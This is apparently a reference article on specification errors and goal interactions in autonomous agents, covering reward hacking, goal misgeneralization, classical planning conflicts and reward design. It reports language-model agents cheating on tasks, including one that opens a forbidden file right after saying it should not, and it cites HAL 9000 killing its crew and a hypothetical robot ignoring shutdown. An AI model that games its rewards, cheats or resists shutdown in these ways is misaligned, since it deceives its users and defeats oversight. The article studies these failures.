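# Errors in specifying goals and unnoticed dependencies between goals in autonomous agents

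## Goals, specifications and the ways goals depend on one another

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to pursue goals that people have given it or trained it to pursue. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software assistants that carry out tasks on a computer. Designers and users decide what the agent should achieve and let it choose how. An agent can therefore behave in a way nobody wanted even when its sensors, code and learning algorithm all work correctly. Someone may have stated the goal imprecisely or left part of it out. Or each goal may be acceptable on its own, but the goals affect one another in a way nobody noticed, so the agent prioritizes a different goal from the one its designers expected.

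Both difficulties grow as agents take on broader tasks. A chess program has one goal. By contrast, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe a factory-yard delivery vehicle that must weigh an expensive, urgent delivery against a safety problem and the manufacturer's legal exposure. They doubt that anyone could prescribe in advance, even in ordinary language, what such a vehicle should do in even a single situation.

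### How an agent receives its goals

A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, receives its goal as a set of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the parcel is at the depot". Some goals need to be reached only once, while others must be maintained. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) contrasts a vehicle's destination, which the vehicle discards as a goal on arrival, with the temperature range that a thermostat maintains. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, separate the description of the desired state from the set of plans for achieving it. This separation matters because the description can be wrong even when every plan for reaching the described state is sound.

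A goal stated as a condition is either met or not, so a planner can't use it to rank two plans that both meet it or both fall short. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle argued that such goals are an insufficient basis for choosing actions. They argued that utilities, numbers that express how good an outcome is, are a more adequate basis, but that using them sacrifices many computational advantages.

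Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, works with numbers from the start. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the agent a number whenever action a takes it from situation s to situation s′. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so as to raise the total. Designers with several goals usually write a reward for each and add them together:

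r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is a weight that sets how much one goal counts relative to the others. The sum does not distinguish duties from preferences. A large enough gain on one term makes up for a loss on any other.

Language-model agents, which are text-generating models connected to tools such as a web browser or a file system, receive their tasks as written instructions. These instructions depend on assumptions that the writer leaves unstated. An interviewer who expects independent work, for example, does not list every forbidden kind of help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cheat when expectations are unstated in this way. Most language-model agents have also gone through reinforcement learning, so their behaviour depends on the rewards used in training as well as the user's instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning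 Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from exploiting a flawed task description in use, though habits from training may well explain some of the behaviour in use.

### Specification errors

A specification sets out what the agent is to achieve, and may be a goal condition, a reward function, a training signal or written instructions. A specification error is a difference between what the designer or user wants and what the specification contains. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a gap between the specification the designer intended and the one the designer implemented. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces this gap to the way people write rewards. A user imagines how the agent will respond and picks a reward that would produce the right behaviour in that imagined agent. If the user is mistaken about the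 agent, or cannot follow the consequences far enough, even a carefully chosen reward can produce behaviour the user did not want.

The simplest kind of specification error is an imprecise term. Harel and colleagues use the example "Clean the office" to show how hard even one goal is to specify. It could refer to an action (sweep here), a substance (remove dust and hair) or a result (the floor should look like this). An existing chess test also used an imprecise phrase, asking agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms" without making clear whether they could use a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues re-ran the test, they replaced the phrase with a request to demonstrate chess ability with other players, and the rate of cheating fell sharply.

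Another kind is the omitted goal or constraint. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. An adequate specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are so obvious to a person that a designer could miss them.

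A specification can also include all the right goals but give them the wrong weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic controller that should keep journey times short and limit carbon emissions by keeping acceleration low, but its reward penalises acceleration too lightly.

Finally, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for the desired outcome and tracks it only in ordinary conditions. In another of their traffic simulations, average speed was the proxy for average journey time. Smaller neural networks learned to merge a car onto a highway by slightly slowing the cars already there, but larger networks learned to leave the car stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake. It also raised average journey time because the stopped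 car never reached its destination.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Four of the rewards gave goals the wrong weights. Performance on the true goal fell as the networks grew in only one of these cases, although it fell with longer training in a second. The other five rewards used a different measure, ignored a cost or monitored too small an area, and performance fell as the networks grew in four of them. A plausible reason for the difference is that every goal still affects the score when the weights are wrong. However, nine hand-built cases cannot establish a general rule, and a weight close enough to zero has much the same effect as leaving the goal out.

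### Specification gaming: the boat race

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification in a way its author did not want. When the specification is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners.

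The researchers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after each hit. It turned in a wide circle there, timing its movement to knock the targets over just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

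The agent worked correctly and was very good at the task its reward defined. The score was a proxy for finishing the course, and presumably a good enough one among human players, since nearly all of them try to finish. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking in these terms. The proxy correlates with the true objective across an ordinary range of behaviour, but an agent that pursues the proxy beyond that range does worse at the true objective. Laidlaw therefore proposes letting the agent pursue the proxy while keeping it close to the ordinary behaviour.

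The example of the boat game shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, but without a count of all the cases they were drawn from, these do not give a rate either. Phan and colleagues measured rates for recent language-model agents. They gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories, with a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a log file that pointed to a colleague's finished work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Adding a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" could lower the rate substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command. A fuller instruction would hardly have helped, since the agent had already stated the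 missing rule itself. The rates are specific to the planted opportunities, so a low rate does not show that an agent would rarely cheat in other situations.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a recent follow-up to the boat race that is harder to interpret. It puts language models in a small text-based grid where the intended behaviour is to travel around a circuit. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a rewarded tile and back off it, and continued after noting the oscillation in its reasoning. This loop earned it an average reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by driving proper laps. The boat earned more points by circling the lagoon than it would have by racing, but GPT-5-mini's loop earned less than proper laps, so it looks at least partly like incompetence. The prompt also didn't state the goal. Telling a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct,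 to complete laps raised its score on the intended task from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without a stated goal.

### A correct specification and a wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that name for cases in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The definition requires competence, so it excludes a robot that simply gets stuck or flails about.

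In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. This reward is correct if the designer wants the agent to get the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned something like "go right". Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

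Raw success rates can be misleading because an agent that runs past coins will still touch some by accident when they lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could be due to the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The two faults differ in how much of the specified reward the agent collects. The boat collected a great deal of the reward its designers had written, and their mistake was in that reward. The coin agent collected little reward in the new levels. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative rewards,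 although it could observe them as it received them.

This distinction depends on what counts as part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and by that definition a designer who always puts the coin on the right has made a specification error. The narrower usage, which includes only what defines success, has the practical advantage of pointing to different repairs. A better reward would have fixed the boat's behavior, while the coin agent needed more varied levels and no change to its reward.

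### Five goal dependencies

Most agents have several goals, though the discussion so far has effectively treated each agent as having only one. A goal dependency is a relation in which pursuing or achieving one goal changes another goal's priority, the resources it requires or the chance of achieving it. Five kinds of goal dependency come up repeatedly.

| Dependency | Everyday example |
|---|---|
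| One goal is a precondition of another | You have to find the car keys before you can drive to work. |
| Two goals draw on one resource | The new roof and the holiday come out of the same savings. |
| Achieving one goal undoes the other | Opening the window for fresh air lets the heat out. |
| One goal restrains the harmful pursuit of another | A courier hurries, but not so much as to lose a driving licence. |
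| Two goals usually coincide and then come apart | The shortest way home is also the quickest until there is a traffic jam. |

Not all dependencies between goals are harmful. An early list of goal relationships, reproduced in Cognitive Science Summaries, includes both goal conflict and goal overlap, where one agent's goals help each other. Goal conflict is the narrower case in which the goals cannot all be met in some situation.

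*A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (Winikoff, 2011) illustrates several ways goals depend on one another with a simple Mars rover that performs experiments at different sites. The experiments share one fuel supply, which may not be enough for all of them. Reaching a site is a precondition for taking a sample there, and the rover must stay until it has finished. If a second experiment sends the rover elsewhere halfway through the sampling, it undoes what the first has achieved.

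Goals that restrain an agent are easier to overlook, because they seem to have no effect as long as they work. Pan and colleagues simulated an epidemic policymaker whose reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger of two trained models imposed restrictions early, when there was little visible sign of infection, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This policy did very well by its reward, but a government that had to keep public consent might have found it impossible to carry out. Political cost was the one term that would have held the policy back. There is a theorem on how bad the result can get when omitted goals share resources with the stated ones.

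### How priorities change when nobody edits them

An agent's gain from working on a goal is roughly the goal's weight multiplied by the improvement within reach, so the goal with the largest weight may not get priority. Suppose a designer gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2, expecting accuracy to come first. A given amount of training would raise the accuracy reward by 0.05 or the brevity reward by 0.5. The weighted gain is then 0.04 for accuracy and 0.10 for brevity, so the agent prioritizes brevity.

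Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report this pattern in the training of language models. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights, and even a large correction to the weights may fail. They recommend rewarding the easy objective only once the hard one has reached a set threshold. Objectives also shift in relation to each other during training. *APEX* (2026), on image-generation models, explains that fixed weights do not keep progress balanced because some objectives give a stronger learning signal at a given time, some stop improving sooner, and all of them act on the same parameters, where they may help or hinder one another.

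Priorities can also change after training, when the surroundings change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only action that earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests and left the reward function unchanged. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. Collecting keys, a precondition for opening chests, had taken priority over opening them.

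A similar effect occurs when goals that coincide in training later diverge. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not have this problem.

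### What makes a dependency unrecognised

A change of priority can be correct behaviour. In Winikoff's design, a rover that runs short of fuel suspends an experiment and resumes it when it has enough, as its designer intended. Problems arise when the designer, the agent or both do not account for the dependency.

Designers tend to examine goals and components one at a time, which, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.7 Interaction deviations*, will not reveal deviations that arise from interactions. An agent that does represent a dependency its designers missed may act reasonably and still surprise people. For example, a delivery robot may calculate that its battery will not cover two errands and drop the one its owner cared about.

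Conversely, a programmer may know that a rover must not drive off while it is sampling, but the agent will not take this into account unless the program represents it. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) addressed this problem, but eight years later Winikoff found that common agent platforms, including Jason, JACK and 2APL, did not check for interactions between goals. Both failures occurred in the boat race, where the researchers had not noticed that the agent could score well without finishing, and the agent had no goal of finishing that could conflict with scoring points.

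One remedy is to write the dependencies down. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) has the designer list, for every goal, the other goals that the agent may pursue at the same time. For example, recharging a battery and replacing it should not be pursued together. The agent therefore relies on the list being correct, and the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty goals. Checking pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more goals. One battery charge may be enough for any two of three errands but not for all three, and this kind of hidden conflict, which has also been formally defined, would pass every check on the list.

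## A block-stacking planner whose two goals undo each other

The Sussman anomaly is a problem with three toy blocks that shows how a planner can go wrong even though its goal is complete and correct. It is named after Gerald Sussman, who described it in 1973 in work on a planning program named HACKER. Block C starts on top of block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The planner has two goals, A on B and B on C, which together describe a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

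### Why neither order works

Suppose the planner first tackles the goal of putting A on B. C is in the way, so the planner moves C to the table and then puts A on B, which meets that goal. To put B on C, it now has to pick up B, but A is on top of B. It must take A off again, which undoes the first goal.

The planner can also start by putting B on C, which takes only one move because both blocks are clear. But that move leaves A under both blocks. To put A on B, the planner has to take B and C off A, so B is no longer on C.

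| Action | A on B first | B on C first | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear A (C to the table) | Put B on C | Clear A (C to the table) |
| 2 | Put A on B | Clear A (B and C to the table), undoing B on C | Put B on C |
| 3 | Clear B (A to the table), undoing A on B | Put A on B | Put A on B |
| 4 | Put B on C | Clear B (A to the table), undoing A on B | |
| 5 | Put A on B again | Put B on C again | |
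| 6 | | Put A on B again | |

The plan in the last column takes three actions and undoes nothing. The first action clears A, which is a step toward putting A on B. The second puts B on C, and the third puts A on B. A planner that completes one goal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever goal it takes first.

The two goals are compatible and correctly specified, since the finished tower is what the user wants. The conflict arises in the intermediate steps and depends on where the blocks start, so someone who read only the goals would have no reason to expect it. If all three blocks started on the table, the planner could put B on C and then A on B without undoing anything.

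Mengers and Brock (2026) similarly argue that although the designer chooses a robot's objectives, the state of the world determines where and when the robot must trade them off. They attribute many failures in tasks with several goals to goal representations that stay fixed while the world changes. Their controller re-ranks the objectives as the robot moves, according to each objective's current gradient, which measures how steeply that objective responds to a small change.

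### Tate's account of interacting goals

Tate's *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975) explains why the planners of the time had difficulty with the blocks. Once a planner has achieved a goal, the goal must stay true until the whole problem is solved, a time Tate calls the goal's holding period. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, worked through its goals one at a time in the order given, and could reverse the order if it found no solution. It did not check whether a later action cut short an earlier goal's holding period, so in effect the goal it was working on took priority over the goals it had already met. On the three blocks it produced the five-action plan, building A on B twice.

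HACKER did keep a record of achieved goals and check for actions that would violate them. When it detected that clearing B undid the goal of having A on B, it reversed the order of the two goals. It detected another violation in that order, but let it stand and ended up with the same result as STRIPS. Reordering the goals didn't help because the solution required splitting one of them.

Tate's program INTERPLAN used each violation to decide what to try next. It began in the same way, with A on B, and reversed the goals when clearing B caused a violation. It then put B on C and ran into the second violation when it tried to clear A. It responded by moving the step of clearing A to just before putting B on C, which Tate calls promoting the step. This produced the three-action plan in about two seconds of computing time. The method assumes that goals can be handled in sequence, and drops that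 assumption only where the planner has found it to be false.

Overlooking how the goals interact adds only two actions in the blocks task, because the planner can always pick the blocks up again, but it can make other tasks impossible. Tate also mentions swapping the values in two registers, which are storage locations in a computer. Copying one value into the other register destroys the value that was there, and no later action can restore it unless the program has saved a copy. In another puzzle, Keys and Boxes, the interactions would prevent a planner like STRIPS from finding any solution.

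### What later planners can and cannot detect

Later planners solve the three-block problem by mixing steps from different goals. An early one was Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, which Luria described ten years later in *Expressing Concern*. NOAH leaves steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. Each time it adds a step, it makes a table of the preconditions that more than one step affects. If one action would delete a fact that another action needs, NOAH schedules the action that needs the fact before the one that deletes it.

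This rule is enough to solve the block problem. Putting A on B covers B, which must be clear before it can go on C, so B has to go on C first. Putting B on C covers C, which must be clear before it can come off A, so C has to come off A before that, which leaves only the three-action plan.

However, a planner can reason only about facts in its model. The blocks model records which block is on which and which blocks are clear. If C were freshly painted and would stain the table, the planner would still put it there, because the model does not represent stains. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that this risk of side effects from underspecified goals may increase when planners use models learned from data, but suggests that learned models may also have features that help reduce it. It is a position paper and does not measure the risk.

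NOAH also missed some conflicts that a richer model could have included. Luria points out that it checked only for steps that deleted one another's preconditions. It did not compare a plan's effects with the user's other goals. Adding all those goals to the table would have made NOAH very slow. Somebody would also have had to list them, and people rarely state a goal until something threatens it.

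### Luria's concerns

Luria's own planner, KIP, was part of the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered questions about the UNIX operating system. Luria observed that human consultants consider only a few of the ways a plan might fail, and designed KIP to do the same. Each stored plan came with a list of "concerns", the aspects of the plan most likely to make it fail. A condition concern is about something the plan needs, such as paper in the printer. A goal conflict concern is about an effect of the plan that may clash with something the user wants.

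For example, a user asks how to move a file named paul to the file named mary. The UNIX command for this also deletes any existing file named mary. The user hasn't mentioned keeping that file, but KIP's knowledge base includes a general interest in preserving the contents of one's files. KIP turns this interest into a specific goal only if a plan threatens it. Because this plan does, KIP gives the user the command and warns that the existing file will be deleted.

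KIP rates each concern from one to ten, based on how likely the problem is and how much it would matter. It ignores concerns with low ratings. If the rating is high, it changes the plan or looks for another plan. If the rating is in between, it keeps the plan and tells the user about the concern. When someone asks how to print a file, KIP therefore warns that the plan will fail if the printer is out of paper, which happens often, but doesn't mention that the printer could be offline.

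Luria wrote the concerns by hand, drawing on personal experience and conversations with other UNIX users. The concerns sped up the search for conflicts that an expert had already thought of, but they could not reveal any that nobody had anticipated. Luria demonstrates the method with worked examples and does not measure how many conflicts it misses.

### Five types of goal conflict

Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, draws five types of goal conflict from Luria's work. Atkinson treats them as a security concern because an attacker who could create the right conditions could provoke any of them deliberately. The file examples below come from Luria, and the robot examples are hypothetical.

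| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised intent | An explicit goal conflicts with a default policy or an unstated intention. | A user moves a file and wipes out an existing file with the same name. |
| Violated defaults | The agent relies on a normal condition without checking that it holds. | A plan for editing a file assumes that the user owns it, but the file is Jim's and the user can't change it. |
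| Unintended effects | The agent uses a plan in a new situation, where it has direct effects that the model leaves out. | A cleaning robot washes an unsealed wooden floor for the first time and warps the boards. |
| Expressed conflict | A person tells the agent that there is a conflict, with or without a reason. | A nurse tells a hospital robot that it can't deliver the linen and keep the corridor clear. |
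| Effects cascade | A plan's side effects cause a conflict elsewhere, which may cause more. | A robot parks to recharge and blocks a second robot, whose late delivery stops a packing line. |

The types overlap. For example, the floor-washing robot also compromises an unstated intention, since its owner presumably wants to keep the floor. Unlike the other types, expressed conflict describes how the agent finds out about a conflict, which any of the others could have caused. The list is useful as a checklist, but Atkinson has no data on how common each type is.

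Atkinson gives three possible causes of compromised intent. The model may leave out a causal link. The model may include the link, but finding the conflict may take a longer chain of reasoning than the planner's search allows. Finally, the planner may be able to relax a constraint because of priorities or other conditions that nobody knew about.

### HAL 9000: a fictional case of a relaxed policy

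Atkinson illustrates compromised intent with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is fictional, so the story isn't evidence of how real systems behave, but it makes the mechanism easy to follow.

HAL's explicit goal, which is secret and has the highest priority, is to investigate the monolith at Jupiter. It also has a default policy of protecting the crew. The two conflict later in the mission, and HAL resolves the conflict by killing the crew. On Atkinson's reading, HAL relaxes the default policy to achieve the explicit goal. It can do this because it is certain that it can complete the mission without the crew.

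As long as the mission depends on the crew, any plan that kills them also defeats the mission, so the mission goal protects them however weak the safety policy is. Once HAL is certain that it can complete the mission alone, only the policy protects them, and HAL can set that policy aside without anyone editing its priorities. A designer could prevent this by making crew safety a constraint that no goal can override. HAL might then have no acceptable plan left, so the designer would also have to decide what it should do in that case, such as stop and report the conflict.

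Atkinson also describes a milder outcome, which he calls indifference. The system resolves a conflict by dropping a goal a person gave it, perhaps because other goals have higher priority, and the person sees only that nothing happens. More seriously, a battlefield or rescue robot with a built-in goal of self-preservation might ignore a command to shut down. Atkinson presents this as a possibility for future robots and reports no case of it.

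### Detecting interactions while an agent runs

STRIPS works out a complete plan before anything moves. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, choose from a library of ready-made plans as they go. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2008) gives the example of an agent that has to get home. It can catch a train if one is due soon, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus. If it walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed, the train plan fails and the agent chooses another that suits the current conditions.

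An agent with several goals may switch between several unfinished plans, and one plan can interfere with another. The common platforms that Winikoff criticised did not check for this, so an agent could pursue two conflicting goals at once. Engineers can look for some conflicts when they design the agent, but others depend on facts that change while it runs, such as how much fuel is left.

Winikoff's *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* proposes that programmers attach requirements to plans, and uses the same Mars rover to show how an agent can check them. The agent calculates the fuel for each drive from the distance, and recalculates it whenever the rover's location changes. The requirement to stay at the site applies only while the rover is sampling. The agent combines the requirements of the individual steps into a lower and an upper estimate for the whole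 plan. It needs both because it may have several ways to carry out a step and may have to try more than one.

Suppose the rover has 30 units of fuel and two experiments that need 20 units each. The agent suspends goals whose removal would ease the shortage, one at a time so that it suspends no more than it has to. Here it suspends one experiment. If the rover then finds a route to the suspended experiment's site that needs only 10 units, the two experiments need 30 units in total and the agent resumes that experiment.

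The agent uses a similar method for conditions that must stay true. While the rover is sampling, the agent checks the next action for each of its other goals. If a goal's next action would be to drive away, the agent suspends that goal until the sample is complete.

Two goals may also share a step. If the rover has two experiments to do at the same site, it needs to drive there only once. Winikoff lets the programmer give priority to other experiments at the rover's current location, so that the rover finishes them before it leaves.

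This approach saves the programmer from having to work out which goals are compatible, because each plan lists only its own requirements and the agent compares them. But the programmer still has to supply those requirements. If drilling for one experiment shakes a sensor that another experiment is using, and nobody has recorded that the sensor must be still, the agent will run both experiments together.

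Suspending goals would not reliably solve the three-block problem either. By default, an agent in this framework drops a goal once it comes true. If it put A on B first, it would drop that goal, take A off to move B, and finish with B on C and A on the table. STRIPS, by contrast, went back and repaired the broken goal. Requiring A to stay on B would not help, because the agent would suspend the goal of putting B on C indefinitely.

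### How hard it is to be sure

Atkinson states that guaranteed detection of goal conflicts during planning is computationally intractable, but gives no proof. The number of possibilities is certainly large. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the ways in which an agent can achieve a single goal when every goal has j suitable plans, every plan except those at the bottom has k subgoals, and there are d layers of goals. If no action fails, the number is

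j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1))

With three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers, this gives 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. A second goal multiplies the possibilities, because the agent can interleave the two sets of actions. For two sequences of ten actions each, there are 184,756 ways to do this. But a problem with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard, since a good method may rule out most of them without trying them, as NOAH does with the blocks.

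Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) proved a more precise result in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*. A goal-plan tree shows the alternative plans for each goal and the subgoals each plan requires. In their rover example, a soil experiment requires the rover to move to a site, analyse the soil and transmit the results. The rover can transmit them directly or move closer to the lander first. The goal-plan tree problem is to decide whether the agent can schedule its plans to achieve every top-level goal, satisfy every plan's conditions and not run out of resources.

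Shaw and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed schedule quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But a method that always found the answer quickly would also solve a large class of other problems quickly, including many for which nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

The proof shows how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, into a goal-plan tree. One of their examples asks for values of a, b and c that make this formula true:

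(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Each bracket becomes a subgoal, and each option inside it becomes a plan for achieving that subgoal. The agent has one unit of a resource for each letter. The plans for "a" and "not a" both need the same unit, so the agent can't use both, just as a can't be both true and false. Carrying out the plan for c once can achieve both subgoals. Finding a workable schedule therefore solves the puzzle. None of these plans has preconditions, so competition for resources and shared steps are enough to make the problem hard, even when no plan undoes another's work.

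This result covers agents that have a fixed library of plans and know all the relevant conditions and resources. It does not cover planners that build plans from individual actions, and it is narrower than Atkinson's statement about goal conflicts in general. It also concerns the worst case, so particular sets of goals may be easy. A workable schedule is enough to prove that goals are compatible, but no known method gives an equally short proof of every conflict.

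Some planners can still identify which goals conflict. A thesis by Eifler develops algorithms that find the smallest sets of goals that a planner can't meet together. The algorithms can find conflicts that checking pairs of goals would miss, such as the one among three errands that share a battery charge. The planner can then explain why it left out goal Q by naming a goal A that the user would have to give up to achieve Q.

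Shaw and colleagues also tested how much an agent gains by reasoning about interactions between goals. They gave simulated agents 30 goals that drew on five types of resource. One agent started only the goals it had enough resources to finish, while the other started all of them and often ran out. When resources were low or moderate, the reasoning agent achieved 36 to 96 per cent more goals in about the same time. In a test with 20 goals that could also interfere with one another, the agent without this reasoning did not achieve all of them even when it had resources to spare. The researchers built the models by hand, including the interactions, so the tests measured gains only for conflicts already described to the agent.

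## Expert reward designers and the hungry-thirsty agent

The hungry-thirsty domain is a small simulated world in which an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it to study what makes a good reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to test how well people trained in reinforcement learning can write one. More than half of the 30 participants wrote a reward function that described the wrong task.

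The block-stacking planners had a correct goal but worked towards it in the wrong order. With the hungry-thirsty agent, the error is in the goal itself, because the designer has to decide how many points, if any, to give for meeting a precondition.

### The rules and the score

The world is a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 squares, with some walls. Food and water are in two different corners, chosen at random for each new agent. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating ends its hunger for one step only. Drinking ends its thirst, which returns with a probability of 0.1 on each later step. Eating fails if the agent is thirsty or is not at the food.

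The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking matters only because the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The best behaviour is therefore to drink when thirsty, walk to the food, and eat until thirst returns.

The designer controls this behaviour through four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
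| Not hungry | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write a reward as [a, b, c, d]. The score itself, treated as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

### Why a good reward may include drinking

Singh and colleagues searched through 3,240 rewards for the one whose agents ate most often over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best was [-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Under this reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 on each step if it is thirsty and 0.01 if it is not, so drinking reduces its loss by 0.04 per step.

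A perfect planner would not need this bonus, but a learner starts without knowing the link between water and food. With [0, 0, 1, 1] it gets no points until it happens to drink, reach the food and eat before thirst returns. The bonus gives it some feedback as soon as it drinks. Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and Booth and colleagues note that it helps many algorithms learn this task faster.

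The bonus has to be small. In the search, performance peaked when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but made that so attractive that it did not eat enough. The winning reward function avoids this by penalizing both hungry states. An agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 on every step, so it has a reason to leave. The function also gives more for being thirsty after a meal (1.0) than for not being thirsty after one (0.5). This looks odd but does little harm, because thirst occurs at random and the agent can't cause it.

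### A worked example: one point for each need

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each of its two needs that is satisfied. The rewards for the four states are then [0, 1, 1, 2]. This ranks the states sensibly, since the best state gets the most points and the worst gets none.

One policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent is then always hungry and never thirsty, and earns 1 point a step. The other policy is to eat until thirsty, fetch water and go back to the food. The distance between the food and the water determines which policy earns more.

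The calculation assumes that on each step the agent acts, then may become thirsty, and the reward depends on the state at the end of the step. The agent is never thirsty at the end of a step it spends drinking. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back. The figures are long-run averages that don't account for the 200-step limit or any discounting of later rewards.

Take a distance of 3 steps. A round trip starts just after one drink and ends with the next.

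| When thirst arrives | Probability | Steps in the trip | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the walk | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second step | 0.09 | 5 | 2 |
| Third step | 0.081 | 7 | 3 |
| At the food | 0.729 | 17 on average | 23 on average |

In the last row, the agent earns 3 points on the walk out. It then eats ten times on average. Each meal is worth 2 points except the last, when thirst arrives and the agent earns only 1, so the meals bring in 19. The walk back earns nothing and the drink earns 1. The averages over all four rows are:

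points: 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.081 × 3 + 0.729 × 23 = 17.29

steps: 0.1 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.081 × 7 + 0.729 × 17 = 13.71

Dividing the first by the second gives 1.26 points a step, which beats the 1 point for drinking forever. The reward works.

At 8 steps, the agent reaches the food before thirst returns on only 43 per cent of its trips. The average trip takes 16.70 steps and earns 14.30 points, or 0.86 a step. Drinking forever still earns 1 point a step, so an agent that maximises this reward never eats. Its true score is zero, whereas making the trips would have kept it free of hunger on about 26 per cent of steps.

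For a distance of n steps, let f = 0.9ⁿ be the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. The eating policy then earns

10(1 + f) / (21 − 10f)

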